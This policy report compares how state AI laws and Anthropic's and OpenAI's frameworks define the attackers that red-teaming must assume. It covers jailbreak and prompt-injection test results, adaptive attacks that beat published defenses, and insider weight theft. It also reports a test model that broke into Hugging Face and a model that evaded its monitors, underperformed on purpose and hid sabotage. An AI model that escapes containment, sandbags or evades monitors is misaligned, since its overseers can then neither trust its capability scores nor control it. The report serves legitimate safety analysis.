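### Could the new office define an attacker by rule?

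Section 1429 authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It also lets DIGIT "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if DIGIT determines that they would promote safety and transparency in line with the law's purpose. The examples include sharing plans and protocols and sending frameworks to the office, and the list is expressly open-ended. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

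A disclosure rule would have the firmest basis, since the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" in its findings. DIGIT could require large developers to state, for each test of their safeguards, the attacker's assumed skill and access, the hours the testers spent, and the number of attempts they made per request. Developers would still choose what kind of attacker to assume, but readers could compare their choices.

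The word "consider" gives developers only a weak argument that DIGIT cannot impose new reporting requirements, because an agency does not need permission to consider something and the first sentence already gives DIGIT power to make rules. The developer's right to redact published documents is a more serious obstacle, so DIGIT might prefer to receive sensitive details about an attacker in confidence. However, the law's exemption from public-records requests covers incident reports and assessments of internal use, and does not mention other material that a new rule might require. DIGIT would need to find another exemption or ask only for broad categories of attacker.

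DIGIT would find it much harder to choose the attacker itself, for instance by requiring every developer to test against three trained biologists working for six months. The amended act contains no testing duty that DIGIT could use to impose this requirement. It also refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", which suggests that the company decides what to measure and where to set the thresholds. Because legislators removed both "sophisticated actors" and the testing procedure, a court might also conclude that they did not expect an agency to restore them.

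DIGIT could respond that section 1429 mentions safety as well as transparency, and that nobody can review the "adequacy of mitigations" without assuming some attacker. This argument supports requiring developers to choose an attacker and disclose their choice. It is weaker support for a rule that chooses the attacker for them, because the sentence that mentions safety is about reporting and publication. A non-binding guide with sample attacker profiles might be more practical. Developers could depart from the guide, but they would find it hard to describe their methods "in detail" without explaining why they did so.

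DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules under section 1429 by early December 2026, so developers will probably have to write their first New York frameworks from the statute alone. Many may reuse the frameworks they wrote for California.

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill known as the RAISE Act 2.0, described in StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years, even if they had no public product. State-licensed examiners would evaluate their safety practices and risk assessments, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a dangerous model's deployment in New York. The bill would bring back versions of two provisions that the legislature dropped from the original RAISE Act. The legislature removed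 independent review before passing that act, and gave up a legal means of stopping a release in the bargain with Hochul.

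## Which state laws name red-teaming, and what legal effect do they give it?

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act of 2025 both name red-teaming, but neither requires companies to do it. Each offers a defense to a company that finds its own violation, and lists red-teaming as one way to find it. The Texas law took effect on January 1, 2026. Colorado never put its law into practice, and its replacement, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, has no such defense.

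Both laws cover much more than frontier models. Either could apply to a small employer that screens job applications with AI, and the harm at issue is more likely to be discrimination than a catastrophe.

### How Colorado's defense was meant to work

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. It required developers of these systems and businesses that used them to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the systems. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law.

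Section 6-1-1706(3) created an affirmative defense, which excuses a defendant that proves certain facts even if the state proves a violation. The company had to show three things:

1. It discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, "adversarial testing or red teaming", or an internal review.
2. It cured the violation as a result.
3. It otherwise complied with a recognized framework for managing AI risk.

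The third condition required a company to comply with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with another recognized framework at least roughly as strict as the act, or with one that the attorney general had designated. But none of the conditions concerned the quality of the test. A company had to prove that its red team had found the problem, but it did not have to say what attacker the team had imitated or how long it had tried.

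The defense worked only against the attorney general, so a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination law. If a developer's testing showed that a system in use had probably caused discrimination, the developer had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every business it knew was using the system. A business that discovered discrimination by its own system also had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

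A company needs a defense only if it has broken the law. If a red team finds a discriminatory flaw before release and the developer fixes it, there is usually no violation. The defense therefore mattered mainly for tests of systems already in use, while the debate over frontier models is largely about testing before release.

### A revoked order's wording in NIST's glossary

Colorado's legislature adopted the term red-teaming as "defined or used by" NIST instead of writing its own definition, so companies had to look for NIST's meaning.

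NIST took its definition from Executive Order 14110. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a NIST guide (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), repeats the first sentence of the order's definition and cites the order. It omits the second sentence, which mentions adversarial methods, so NIST's definition does not mention an adversary. NIST's online glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* has the same wording and cites the guide. The entry was still online in March 2026, more than a year after President Trump revoked the order.

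Colorado's legislators probably did not have this definition in mind. The governor approved their bill on May 17, 2024, about two months before NIST published the guide. NIST already had its older cybersecurity definition, under which a red team does emulate an adversary. The act required compliance with the "latest version" of NIST's risk framework but did not apply that wording to red-teaming. If a company were accused of using too loose a test, its accuser could have argued that only NIST's usage in May 2024 counted. The company could have replied that "defined or used" was deliberately open-ended.

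NIST warns that the terms in its glossary will change as it publishes and withdraws documents, and that many have several definitions. The guide that the entry comes from also addresses only cybersecurity risk, which makes it an odd source for a law about discrimination. On one reading, the revoked order's wording entered Colorado law by reference, but no court is now likely to decide whether that reading is correct. Another state that copied Colorado's phrase would adopt the same definition, unless NIST had changed it by then.

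### What became of Colorado's law

The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but lawmakers postponed it to June 30, 2026, in a special session in August 2025 (Werner, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, 2024, updated later). On April 27, 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement while a lawsuit against the act went ahead (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, said, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

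The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) wrote the next day that the 2024 act "will not take effect". On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called it "never implemented". But section 5 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not repeal the act until January 1, 2027, so the old text may formally have been in force since June 30. If so, the red-teaming defense is legally available for six months, although nobody appears to be enforcing the act.

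The replacement act deals mainly with notices to consumers, documentation, correction of personal data and human review of decisions. A red team is unlikely to discover a missing notice, so the old defense would have been less useful under the new act. The act instead gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. That provision expires on January 1, 2030.

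The attorney general may skip the cure period for a company that violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. This could discourage testing, because a company that ran a test, found a violation and took four months to fix it is easier to accuse of a knowing violation than a company that never ran one.

Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado to clarify that "knowing" covers "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance" and not isolated errors. That reading would protect a company that tests and then fixes what it finds. The attorney general's office had said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind the office.

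Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI developer x.AI might delay the new act, but in late November Zweifel-Keegan still gave January 1 as its effective date.

### Texas asks for less

Texas enacted its law on June 22, 2025, according to AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The act does not define these terms or refer to NIST for their meaning. Since any "testing" is enough, a company would not have to show that its test was a red-team exercise.

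Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and wait 60 days. If by then the company has cured the violation, documented the cure and changed its policies as needed to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. If the case reaches court, the company can defend itself by showing that its own testing had uncovered the violation.

The testing defense does not require a company to cure the violation or follow a risk framework. In the enacted text, compliance with NIST's generative AI profile is a condition that applies only when a company finds the violation through internal review, although the law firm DLA Piper (2025) presented it as a separate safe harbor. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, treats "self-discovery" and the right to cure as separate protections.

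Read literally, the clause would let a company discover a violation, leave it in place and escape liability. A court might well reject that reading, because the act requires courts to interpret it broadly to protect people from foreseeable risks and sets penalties of up to $40,000 a day for continued violations. But the legislature could easily have required a cure by adding "and cures", as Colorado's had done a year earlier.

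The defense also fits poorly with the rest of the Texas law, because most of the prohibitions on private companies require intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and unequal results alone do not prove that intent. Red-teaming can show what a system does, but a company usually knows its own intent without testing. The most likely exception is when an employee built the prohibited purpose into the system without the company's knowledge.

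Another clause removes much of the legal reason to test against outsiders. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. If a user jailbreaks a chatbot and makes it urge people to commit crimes, the developer can raise this defense even if it never tested the chatbot against jailbreaks.

| | Colorado, 2024 act | Texas, 2025 act | Colorado, 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
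| Status in early December 2026 | Never implemented; repeal due January 1, 2027 | In effect | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Red-teaming | A route to a defense, as NIST defines or uses the term | A route to a defense, undefined | Not mentioned |
| Cure | A condition of the defense | Not a condition; a separate 60-day right | 60 days after notice, with exceptions, until 2030 |
| Risk framework | A condition of the defense | A condition only for internal review | No defense based on one |
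| Required strength of the test | None | None | Not applicable |

### A weak test and a strong test of the same system

Suppose two employers, Alder and Birch, use identical systems to screen résumés. At each company, a rogue employee has secretly told the system to reject applicants over 50 who have a gap in their work history. Each company tests the system with pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's age, and one pair in 100 would expose the hidden rule.

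Alder tries 20 pairs, which gives it about an 18% chance of finding the rule (1 − 0.99^20). Birch tries 500 and has a more than 99% chance. In this example, Alder finds nothing, while Birch finds the rule and removes it.

Under Colorado's 2024 act, Birch could have used the defense if it also followed a recognized framework, but Alder could not, because it had discovered no violation. Alder might still have argued that it took reasonable care, since the act presumed this of a company that met its other duties, such as completing impact assessments. If nobody had complained, Alder would have paid and reported nothing, while Birch would still have had to report its own violation to the attorney general.

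If a Texas court treats the employee's intent as the company's, Birch has a defense even if it follows no framework. Alder has no defense based on testing, but it can wait for the attorney general's notice and then use its 60 days to cure the violation. Birch's advantage is greatest if the violation cannot be cured, perhaps because other people now hold the jobs. The penalty is then $80,000 to $200,000 per violation.

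Whether that is enough to make Alder test harder depends on its chance of getting caught. Suppose the larger test costs an extra $10,000 and Alder faces one incurable violation at the minimum penalty. If Alder knew its system had such a flaw, the larger test would pay for itself once the chance of getting caught passed about 15%. If Alder instead thought there was a one-in-five chance of a flaw, the chance of getting caught would have to be about 77%. Several violations or the cost of a scandal would lower that figure, but a company that expects little enforcement could reasonably choose the cheaper test.

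Neither company thought to imitate the right adversary, a disloyal employee. A tester with one in mind might have read the system's instructions and found the rule in minutes, without trying any résumés. Under both states' defenses, choosing the right adversary helps a company only by improving its chance of finding a problem.

### The case for rewarding any test

There is a good argument for ignoring the quality of the test. In both states, a test earns a defense only if it finds something, so running one is not enough. Even Alder's cheap test had nearly a one-in-five chance of exposing the rule, which is much better than not looking, and small businesses may be unable to afford anything more.

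A quality standard could also backfire. A company that records a violation creates evidence against itself, and the defense reduces that risk. If the company had to prove afterward that its red team was skilled enough, its lawyers might advise it not to look for violations. Colorado's condition that the company cure the violation seems a better safeguard than a standard for testers, because it protects the people affected however the company found the problem.

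The argument is strongest for harms that a company can find and correct after release, such as bias in a hiring system. It is much weaker for the catastrophic risks that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address. A developer cannot undo a mass poisoning, and a defense available only after a violation gives the developer little extra reason to run a demanding test before release.

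## What attackers do developers assume when the law leaves the choice to them?

Anthropic and OpenAI describe their assumed attackers most clearly for biological and chemical weapons. Both worry about people with basic technical training who want a known weapon, and about experts who want a new one. They are vaguer about hackers and thieves, and neither company's framework gives the hours or attempts an attacker may spend. In the jailbreak tests that OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, AI systems did much of the attacking, so the results are hard to compare with what the people described in its framework could do.

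### Legal frameworks and voluntary policies

Both companies had voluntary safety policies before SB 53 required them to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, so each now maintains two documents. OpenAI (2026) announced its legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on May 28, 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of its safety plans under the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI's voluntary policy is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), last updated on April 15, 2025, which the company still treats as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

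Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. Its better-known *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect on July 8. In a footnote, the company explains that the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and that separate documents deal with SB 53's definition.

This division affects enforcement because California can penalize a developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, but a promise in a separate voluntary policy is probably enforceable only if the framework incorporates it. The state may therefore be unable to hold Anthropic to its most detailed public account of the attackers it assumes. OpenAI described the attackers it assumes in the legal document itself but kept plenty of discretion, since whether a model has reached a threshold depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available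 evidence".

### The attackers in each document

The table compares Anthropic's voluntary policy with OpenAI's legal framework. Much of what Anthropic writes about thieves is in its industry-wide recommendations, which it does not promise to follow alone.

| Part of the specification | Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 8, 2026) | OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 28, 2026) |
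|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons: skill | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background |
| Known weapons: resources | Individuals or fairly small teams; money not stated | Not stated |
| New weapons: skill | A team with support from recent PhDs of top programs | An expert, or no human at all |
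| New weapons: resources | Millions of dollars | Not stated |
| Cyber misuse | Not stated; no threshold for hacking | "Small organizations", or no human at all |
| Weight theft | From opportunistic thieves up to top-tier states and insiders with full access, depending on the model's abilities | Insiders, without further detail; outsiders' skill and resources not stated |
| Access for misuse | The company's products, or stolen or modified weights | Not stated |
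| Time and number of attempts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Actors expressly excluded | Sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state, under a 2025 security standard | None stated |

The companies' beginners are more capable than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' example, who has little or no experience in the relevant field. This makes the companies' thresholds easier to cross, because a graduate needs less help from a model than a layperson does. Suppose a model could guide a biology graduate, but not a bookkeeper, through a dangerous procedure. It would cross both companies' thresholds but might look harmless in a study that recruited bookkeepers.

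Both companies also specify which tools the attacker would have without the new model. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Anthropic, in its threshold for new weapons, compares against a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. An old baseline is the cautious choice because it counts gains that accumulate across models. If each of ten successive models raised a novice's chance of success by one percentage point, a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would measure a gain of one point each time, although the total gain had reached ten.

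OpenAI says less about nuclear and radiological weapons. It builds safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, arguing that much of the knowledge needed for a nuclear weapon is secret and that materials such as uranium are hard to get. Researchers outside classified programs therefore cannot fully study the danger. These are reasonable grounds for setting priorities, but they leave OpenAI with no public description of a nuclear attacker, even though SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes nuclear weapons.

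### How one model can get different ratings

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. A model is in Tier 1 if it gives experts "minor uplift" or lowers barriers for them. It reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, and Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model connected to laboratory equipment also reaches Tier 3 if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without a human.

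Anthropic has one threshold for known weapons and another for new ones. To cross the threshold for new weapons, a model must be able to stand in for a type of specialist that might number only in the hundreds worldwide. A well-resourced team must be able to use it for the entire project, from designing an agent to dispersing it, and the potential harm must be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

Four hypothetical models show how these definitions diverge.

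| What the model can do | Anthropic's thresholds | OpenAI's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Guide a graduate through making a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm | Known-weapons threshold crossed | Tier 2 |
| Save a trained specialist months of work on a known weapon, in terms a graduate could not follow | Probably neither crossed | Probably Tier 1 |
| Enable an expert to develop a new agent, but not to disperse it | Probably neither crossed | Arguably Tier 3 |
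| Replace a world-leading specialist for a well-funded team throughout a project to build a new weapon | New-weapons threshold crossed | Tier 3 |

The specialist in the second row could be the "individual with advanced scientific expertise" in the U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines. Neither company has a threshold that clearly fits this person. The institute says a model adds less risk when an attacker is already likely to succeed. That could justify the omission, but only if the specialist would have succeeded without the model. Someone with a doctorate in a neighboring field might have failed without it, and someone who would otherwise have given up might try if the model saved them months of work.

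In the third row's case, the two companies could apply different safeguards as well as different labels. OpenAI might have to treat the model as one of its most dangerous, while Anthropic could reasonably conclude that its stricter expectations for new weapons did not yet apply. Even if the companies agreed completely about what the model can do, their ratings would differ because Anthropic asks whether a team could finish the whole project and OpenAI asks whether an expert could develop the threat.

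The attacker tier a developer assumes can also change a safeguard test. Testers imitating an expert ask narrower questions than those imitating a beginner, and these may not look dangerous. A safeguard that blocks every request for step-by-step instructions might stop a beginner but do little to stop an expert who needs help with one step.

### Hackers, thieves and insiders

OpenAI's cyber tiers begin with how much a model helps people and end with what the model can do itself. At Tier 2, a model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI does not define "small organization", which could mean four criminals with a rented server or a well-funded company that breaks into phones for governments. The same model might transform what the criminals can do but save the company only a few hours a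 week.

At Tier 3, a model with suitable tools can, without human guidance, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level instruction. This tier fits SB 53's clause on cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. By including Tier 2, OpenAI has also committed to assessing some human attackers whom the law probably lets it ignore.

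Anthropic lists no threshold for cyber misuse in its voluntary policy. The policy describes the science graduate and the million-dollar team, but no comparable attacker who wants to use a model to break into a hospital. Anthropic may describe hackers in its compliance framework, because SB 53's definition includes some cyberattacks.

On theft, the two companies differ in the opposite direction. OpenAI lists controls such as encryption, approval by several people, logging and data center inspections. It also screens staff, monitors them for unusual activity, and has testers attack its security. These descriptions don't specify how capable a thief the controls should stop. Two companies could both encrypt their weights and log every access, yet one might resist only an ordinary criminal and the other a foreign intelligence service.

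Anthropic bases the security it recommends on the attacker that security should stop. For models that help beginners make known weapons, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft". For models that help with new weapons, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of RAND's five levels, which aims to stop most routine operations by the leading state hackers but not the operations those hackers care about most. It recommends about the same level once AI can automate the work of top research teams. At that point, it also wants developers to show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" would not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe.

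SL4 looks too low for that aim, since a leading state would surely make such a model a priority target. Anthropic answers that security should match the strongest plausible attacker outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. If a state and its developers joined such a regime, others would not need to treat them as potential thieves. The argument depends on a regime that does not yet exist, and a government that joined one could still have reasons to steal a rival's weights.

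Anthropic does not always commit to stronger defenses when it assumes a stronger attacker. For new weapons, it recommends that developers make jailbreaking unreliable even for well-resourced and well-staffed attackers. For its own models, it promises protection "at least as strong as" its existing ASL-3 safeguards, extended to more kinds of use. Anthropic applies those safeguards, which include filters that screen prompts and answers, to models that could help beginners. The company may well do more than this minimum, but it assumes a strong attacker when deciding whether a model is dangerous, while its minimum defenses were designed around a weaker one.

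The ASL-3 security standard also explicitly excludes some insiders from the attackers it must stop. In May 2025, Anthropic widened this exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger at this level comes from many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's refusals across many kinds of request, was more likely than theft to cause this, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway.

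This reasoning works if a disloyal employee sells the weights to one buyer who keeps them private. It is less convincing if the employee posts them online, because anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without its filters. A jailbreak is also easier to fix than a leak, since the company can update its filters but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

Anthropic takes a much stricter view of insiders once AI can automate research. Its industry recommendations then cover malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive. An employee excluded from the assumed threat for one model can therefore be central to it for a more capable one. A reader told only that Anthropic "protects against insider threats" would not know which standard applied.

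### How hard the attacker tries

Neither document gives an attack budget in hours or attempts. Before October 2024, Anthropic's policy referred to its own testers using 1% of compute for elicitation (drawing out a model's full abilities). Anthropic replaced that figure with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries", because specific methods can become outdated as research advances.

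The replacement was better in principle, because an attacker's effort has no fixed relation to the cost of training a model, but it was harder to check. An outsider with the right records could have confirmed whether Anthropic had spent 1%. To judge whether the company had matched its adversaries, the outsider would have needed to know which adversaries it had in mind. The July 2026 policy mentions the requirement only in its list of past changes. Anthropic now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

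A developer's tests can leave out methods that an ordinary user could try. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as best-of-N (trying repeatedly and keeping the best answer) and asking the model to reason step by step. Anyone with a chat window can do both. Anthropic judged the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models to be low, and it began tracking such gaps.

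Anthropic has since set a more concrete yardstick for jailbreaking in its plans for models that can automate research. It wants its internal red team to be better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. The company can measure this by comparing what each group finds, but bounty hunters prefer a legal reward, so the comparison may leave out criminals who sell jailbreaks.

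Anthropic's Risk Reports, which it promises to publish every three to six months, could include more detail about attackers. Each report must describe the threat models behind the company's assessment and estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic may redact sensitive passages, but since July 2026 its policy has required it to disclose every redaction.

### What changed in 2026

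Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, under the original version, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic argues that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace and would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier.

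The rewrite kept powerful attackers in the policy but weakened the promises about them. State-backed teams and rogue executives now appear in the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Its own plans for the same level of capability include ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic could keep this promise by doing the research, even if it still couldn't stop such an attacker.

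A smaller revision in May 2026 directly changed the assumed attacker. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes that covers Anthropic's assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, records the earlier threshold for new weapons. A model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised threshold refers to a "well-resourced team" and requires the model to replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic said it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern".

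This change means fewer models will cross the threshold, because replacing a world-leading specialist takes more ability than giving significant help. But once a model does cross it, a developer following Anthropic's recommendations has to defend against a richer and better-staffed team. A model might save a modest expert group a year of work but still leave it needing one rare specialist. That model could have crossed the old threshold but probably would not cross the new one, although the danger from that group is the same.

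Anthropic's short explanation isn't enough to judge whether the change was wise. A threshold that nearly every advanced model crosses does little to help a company decide which models need exceptional protection, so a narrower definition may direct effort to the worst danger. But the policy no longer has a threshold aimed at moderately funded experts, who probably outnumber teams with millions of dollars.

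OpenAI's main change concerned the model itself as an adversary. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached the Critical level for hacking under its voluntary policy. Eleven days later, it said it was rewriting that policy, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said the policy, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fit the systems it was building.

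OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that escaped. According to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It had misjudged the skill of an attacker, which in this case was its own software. Nobody outside OpenAI could have challenged the assumption before the break-in, because the company had not published any assumption about the attacker's skill.

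OpenAI then required monitoring during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release. The monitor examines every token, the fragments of text a model processes, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. According to Constantin, it adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI also paused training for about two weeks. These measures widened the set of adversaries it defended against before it had finished rewriting the policy.

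### Who attacked OpenAI's models?

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level for hacking. That threshold describes what the model can do without a person guiding each step, so it doesn't identify a human attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its protections against harmful hacking caused by either misuse or the model's own misbehavior, and it reports on tests for both.

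For misuse, OpenAI first tested Astra on fixed sets of jailbreak prompts about biology, violence and hacking. AI attackers, including GPT-Red, whose short specification is described earlier, wrote the prompts. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts in each set from an attacker it had not used to produce Astra's training data.

Because the prompts are fixed, they do not test Astra against an attacker who adapts to it. The comparison with OpenAI's earlier models is also uneven. OpenAI had told the AI attackers to defeat those models, so the older models score badly partly because the prompts are ones that work on them. OpenAI acknowledges this and warns that the low scores do not represent the older models' performance in ordinary use. Astra's high refusal rates are therefore good evidence that it resists known attacks but weaker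 evidence that it resists new ones.

In a second test, the attackers could read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. OpenAI reports the results by the number of attempts an attacker is allowed, and Astra succeeds at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is close to what an adversary specification needs, because readers can see how safety declines as an attacker keeps trying, rather than seeing only an average.

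OpenAI ran both tests without the filters and other safeguards that protect the public product, so an attacker in these tests faced a weaker defense than a customer would. The tests don't represent a thief with stolen weights either, because the thief could also remove the model's refusals. They measure how well one layer of defense works. A developer could sensibly want that figure, but it isn't the chance that any particular attacker succeeds.

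These tests partly match the novice in OpenAI's framework. An automated attacker is likely to be better at jailbreaking than a science graduate, and Clymer and colleagues recommend using skilled jailbreakers on a novice's behalf. But in describing the two tests, OpenAI does not explain how many attempts a novice would make or how much a novice would pay for a working jailbreak. Without those figures, a reader can learn that Astra resists jailbreaking better than earlier models but cannot tell whether it resists well enough against a novice.

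The card also gives results for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time at the old rate and about 19% of the time at the new one. At the new rate, an attacker making 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 88% of the time.

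OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's A100 chip, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, which it released in the summer of 2026. The search would have taken about 80 years on one such chip. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, it would have cost more than $700,000, over 23 times the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues allow their novice. The well-resourced team that Anthropic describes, with millions of dollars, could afford the same search.

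Human testers also looked for weaknesses in GPT-5.6. OpenAI mentions "expert humans and external testers" in its summary of the work but counts only the machine hours. The people matter because a computer can generate many jailbreaks without identifying which answers would help someone build a weapon. Readers would learn more about the assumed expert from a figure such as "12 microbiologists for 40 hours each" than from a count of machine hours.

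SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, writes in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions so that the group could probe the model's abilities more deeply. On three measures, the model scored higher than any SecureBio had previously tested. The evaluation shows what an attacker could gain by getting past the filters, but not how hard that would be.

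Astra's defenses also vary with the user. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high-risk, so a tester with a new account and one with a history of suspicious prompts may get different answers to the same question. The extra refusals could stop a clumsy attacker who has already been flagged, but not a careful one who opens a new account. A specification of the attacker for this model should therefore include account history.

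OpenAI reserves its most sensitive hacking and biological capabilities for approved defenders, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. An attacker might try to join either group with false credentials or recruit an existing member, and would then not need a jailbreak. A red team that imitates only anonymous customers would miss this route.

OpenAI's tests of the model as its own adversary match its framework more closely. A model reaches Tier 2 for loss of control partly by being able to "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI tested this directly by instructing Astra to evade its monitors and observing how often it succeeded. Astra could perform badly on purpose without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes escaped detection during sabotage tasks. It is debatable whether these results meet the tier's requirement that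 a model evade detection "reliably".

OpenAI stresses that Astra did these things under instruction. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, where the company was not trying to provoke evasion, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging about the model's inclinations, but flags from a monitor that Astra can evade are a poor measure of its misbehavior. The finding also matters for human attackers, because if a model can hide its abilities from testers, its capability score may be too low. The company could then place it in a tier meant for a less dangerous model before any red team begins work.

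## How much does the choice of attacker change a test's result?

Changing only the attacker can turn a near-perfect test result into a near-total failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 recent defenses for language models. In their original tests, most of these defenses stopped almost every attack, but attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

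### Attackers who adapt

The defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks or prompt injections. Their developers had generally tested them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against automated searches that used little computing power and took no account of how the defense worked. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker see the result of each attempt, revise the attack and try again. They used several kinds of automated search and ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

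Two of the defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of fixed attacks, but an adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for attacks, did better than the study's three other filters, but the search still beat it 71% of the time.

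An automated attacker with no information about a defense called MELON succeeded against it 76% of the time. The same attacker succeeded 95% of the time once the researchers gave it full details of the design, so keeping the design secret helped the defender a little.

These results show that the original tests were too weak, but not how capable a real attacker would need to be to succeed. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort it took to break each defense. Some of their automated attackers also had information that an outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence score for each attempt. In one set of scenarios, the human contestants collectively succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, but a single human tester would probably have done worse than the group.

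### One expert against a random search

Working for the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard*. They assembled 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from public sources. A computer combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any of five areas, such as biological weapons or hacking.

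| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in the expert's 500 | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
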